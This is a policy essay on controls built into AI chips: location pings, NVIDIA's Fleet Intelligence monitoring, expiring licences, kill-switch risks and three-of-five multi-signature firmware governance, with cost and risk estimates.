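China's distrust of American chips continued after the H20. After the United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing restricted imports of it, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter ending 25 October, but then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. Fear of a hidden switch may be part of that wish, but a government that wanted to help its own chipmakers would have reason to restrict imports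 even without that fear.

### Is a location report a kill switch?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that NVIDIA's objections don't apply to location checks. CAIS Action Fund argues that software for answering pings couldn't slow a chip or turn it off, so a chip smuggled into China would keep working. The software would reveal the chip's location only to within about 50 miles. Companies would hold the location records and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Unlike the Clipper chip, the system couldn't help anyone read private communications.

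One way to test this is to ask what each mechanism could do once it was on a chip:

| Mechanism | What its operator learns | Can the operator stop the chip? | What an intruder in the operator's systems could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location pings | Roughly where the chip is | No | Read or falsify locations |
| Monitoring software | The chip's identity, location, power use and errors, and how busy it is | No | Find a customer's chips and see when they are busy |
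| Licences that expire | How much computing the owner asks for | Yes, by not renewing | Let smuggled chips run, or block everyone's renewals |
| Compulsory firmware updates | Whatever the new firmware reports | Yes | Install new rules, including one that stops the chip |

The supporters are right that a ping is not a kill switch. But the ping software would arrive as an update, and a government that can require one update can require another. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the stronger mechanisms officials would study under the original bill could include slowing chips down. The promise that nobody can stop a chip remotely therefore depends on how well later updates are limited.

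Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring software, shows how quickly the terms can change. In December 2025, NVIDIA described it as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It could read information from GPUs but not change their settings, and NVIDIA planned to publish the code that runs on customers' machines. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and its records would help BIS audit where the chips were.

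In *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Stanciuc (2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the new compliance programme is a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. Fleet Intelligence still doesn't appear to be able to stop a chip. In August 2025 NVIDIA defended monitoring software on the grounds that customers knew about it and consented to it, but that consent means much less if a company that refuses can't buy the chips.

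### Surveillance, abuse and accidents

The monitoring service sends NVIDIA readings such as power use and memory traffic. Researchers have used similar readings to tell when a chip is training a model, so the company could probably learn a lot about its customers' schedules. CAIS Action Fund uses this to defend location checks, arguing that a rough location adds little if customers already share power data that might reveal their training schedules. That is a fair defence of location checks, but it also means a government could learn a lot by demanding the rest of the data. CSIS adds that any channel a chip uses to "call home" gives attackers another way in.

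Licences create a different danger, because an official could do harm just by delaying a renewal. Suppose a newspaper that criticises the government runs its website and research tools on a small cloud company's chips. The government might need a court order to close the newspaper, but to stop the chips, an official might only have to leave the cloud company's renewal unsigned for two weeks and call it a technical review. The company's other customers would lose their service too, and might blame the company.

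Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They argue that a guarantee processor that verifies claims but doesn't enforce rules would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. That seems right, but better information would make their existing powers easier to use. For example, a government that can already fine a company for an unauthorised training run could detect such runs much more easily.

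Chips could also stop by accident. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips renews each licence three days before it runs out. If the licensing service failed for two days, the company would barely notice. If it failed for four, all the chips would stop. At $30,000 per chip and a working life of four years, the idle hardware alone would cost about $200,000 a day:

```
price of the chips:    10,000 × $30,000         = $300 million
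cost per idle day:     $300 million ÷ 1,460     = about $205,000
```

The work that customers couldn't do might be worth far more. Longer licences would make such accidents rarer, at the price of slower enforcement.

NVIDIA says a kill switch might endanger systems such as medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Most proposals cover only data-centre chips, so a scanner with its own small GPU would probably keep working. That limit would not protect a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service for analysis.

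Hackers might also try to trigger the self-destruct system that some designs include. Petrie and colleagues would keep it completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

### Lost sales

Location checks would cost little to run. They would need a cheap firmware update and landmark servers, which CSIS estimates would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about half a percent of what NVIDIA earned from licensed chips in China in one quarter. Controls that need new circuits would cost more, because major changes to a chip typically take two to three years and designing a leading AI chip already costs more than $500 million.

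According to CSIS, chip companies worry less about these expenses than about losing customers' trust. A buyer who fears American interference may prefer a supplier whose chips have no such controls, and CSIS thinks companies in Europe and Israel could benefit. It compares this with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software. The comparison is useful but imprecise, because the jet's rising price also put them off. CSIS doesn't estimate how many chip sales American companies would lose.

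Huang has long argued that America should not give up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called giving it up "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). CAIS Action Fund replies, much as IAPS does, that location checks would open more countries to American exports. It also estimates that $5 billion to $7 billion worth of chips were smuggled to China in 2024.

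Both sides could be right, because they are making different comparisons. A buyer in Malaysia who can get H200s without tracking has little reason to want tracking, but one who can't get them at all may gladly accept it in exchange for a licence. Buyers would be much more reluctant to accept a kill switch, because they would have to trust the American government for as long as the chips were in use.

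### Open designs and rules set by the owner

Petrie and colleagues want the design of the guarantee processor to be open source, so that experts from rival countries could look for hidden switches. Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart to check that they matched the design. This would help with the problem China raised over the H20, because Chinese engineers wouldn't have to rely on NVIDIA's word. But an open design protects owners only from secret powers. If the published rules let a government refuse a licence, the government could still abuse that power.

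Another safeguard is to let owners choose the rules for their own chips. A company could use its guarantee processors only to certify facts about its own work, and nobody else could add a rule without its agreement. This avoids most of the political danger, but it can't restrain an owner who wants to do harm. The arrangement may also stop being voluntary, as NVIDIA's customers have found with Fleet Intelligence.

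CSIS prefers a version of this approach. It wants the government to give companies easier access to American chips if they volunteer for checks, and to penalize only those that persistently break the rules. Before any checks became compulsory, the US standards agency, NIST, would study whether they worked.

### Three signatures out of five

If the rules have to bind unwilling owners, splitting the power to change them can make abuse harder. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a rule change should need the signatures of certain key states, or of a large majority of the states taking part. Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Brazil each hold a key, and any three can approve a change:

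1. The manufacturer stores all five public keys in each guarantee processor, where the owner can't alter them.
2. A member that wants to change a rule writes new firmware and shows the others the code.
3. Each member that agrees signs the firmware with its own private key.
4. The guarantee processor counts the valid signatures. It accepts the firmware if at least three members have signed, and rejects it otherwise.

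Neither the United States nor China could use this system to shut down the other's laboratories unless two other members agreed. A thief would need three keys instead of one. If each key had a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least three being stolen that year would be about 0.12 percent.

The key holders also have to be independent of one another. The two agencies that were to share the Clipper keys, for example, belonged to the same government. Similarly, three holders that were close allies could act almost as one.

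The system can also deadlock if chips need a new update every three months to keep working, as they might under FlexHEG. Suppose researchers find a dangerous flaw in the firmware. The United States and the European Union sign the update that fixes it, but China, India and Brazil refuse until the others relax an unrelated rule. When the three months are up, every chip stops, including those in all five members' hospitals. Any three members could therefore threaten to shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign.

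Changing the number of signatures only exchanges one risk for another:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A partial solution would be to require three signatures for new firmware but only two to keep the existing firmware running for another three months. The United States and the European Union could then prevent the shutdown, but the chips would still have the flaw. The members could also agree in advance to allow more time between updates, since Petrie and colleagues would make the interval adjustable. But if the chips could run indefinitely without an update, an owner could avoid a new rule by never updating.

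A member could also leave the agreement. Petrie and colleagues admit that a state with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without the guarantee processor. In their simple model, the agreement would hold if a state that broke it had at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race to dominate AI, the race carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

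A rough calculation shows why these limits matter. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing:

```
at the limits:           0.90 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01
a more confident state:  0.95 × 0.80 × 2   = 1.52
```

At the limits, breaking the agreement is worth about the same as keeping it. The second state thinks the race is safer, its chance of winning is higher and victory is worth more, so it would leave. Nobody can measure these numbers reliably, so the agreement would depend heavily on what each government believed about the danger.

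### Who decides what is beneficial?

Five key holders would leave out nearly all governments. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who works for the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on AI models can make poorer countries more dependent on a few rich ones. According to figures he cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large GPU clusters and China has about 15 percent. He supports controls built into chips, but wants an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to help govern them.

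If votes in such a body were allocated by computing power, those two countries would have about 90 percent of the votes. If every country had one vote, governments with hardly any AI chips could write the rules for the two countries that own most of them, which neither of the two would be likely to accept.

Petrie and colleagues expect that requiring several major states to approve each rule would limit the rules to dangers they all recognise. Rival governments might agree that nobody should secretly train a model far larger than any before it. They are much less likely to agree about military work, because each tends to regard its own weapons research as protection and its rival's as a threat. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had never met an American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid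 to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts accuse Washington of stretching the meaning of national security.

Governments and their citizens can disagree too. A program that identifies protesters in videos might seem beneficial to the police and oppressive to the protesters. Requiring three signatures wouldn't protect the protesters if three governments wanted the program, or if all five wanted to block the software that protesters use to hide their faces. Citizens also disagree with one another. Some think using AI to choose between embryos is good medicine, while others think it is wrong.

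Governments could instead let people compute what they like and punish those who cause harm. A court can hear evidence about what someone intended and what happened, and the accused can appeal. Most countries deal with fraud this way, and it leaves room for uses that the majority dislikes. It works badly for irreversible harm, such as the release of an engineered virus, so the case for requiring permission in advance is stronger for uses that risk such harm.

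People would still disagree about which dangers belong in that category, and they wouldn't all have the same say. An American who thinks the regulator has gone too far can vote for a different government, but a hospital in Brazil that needs the same regulator's signature to keep its chips running has no such vote.
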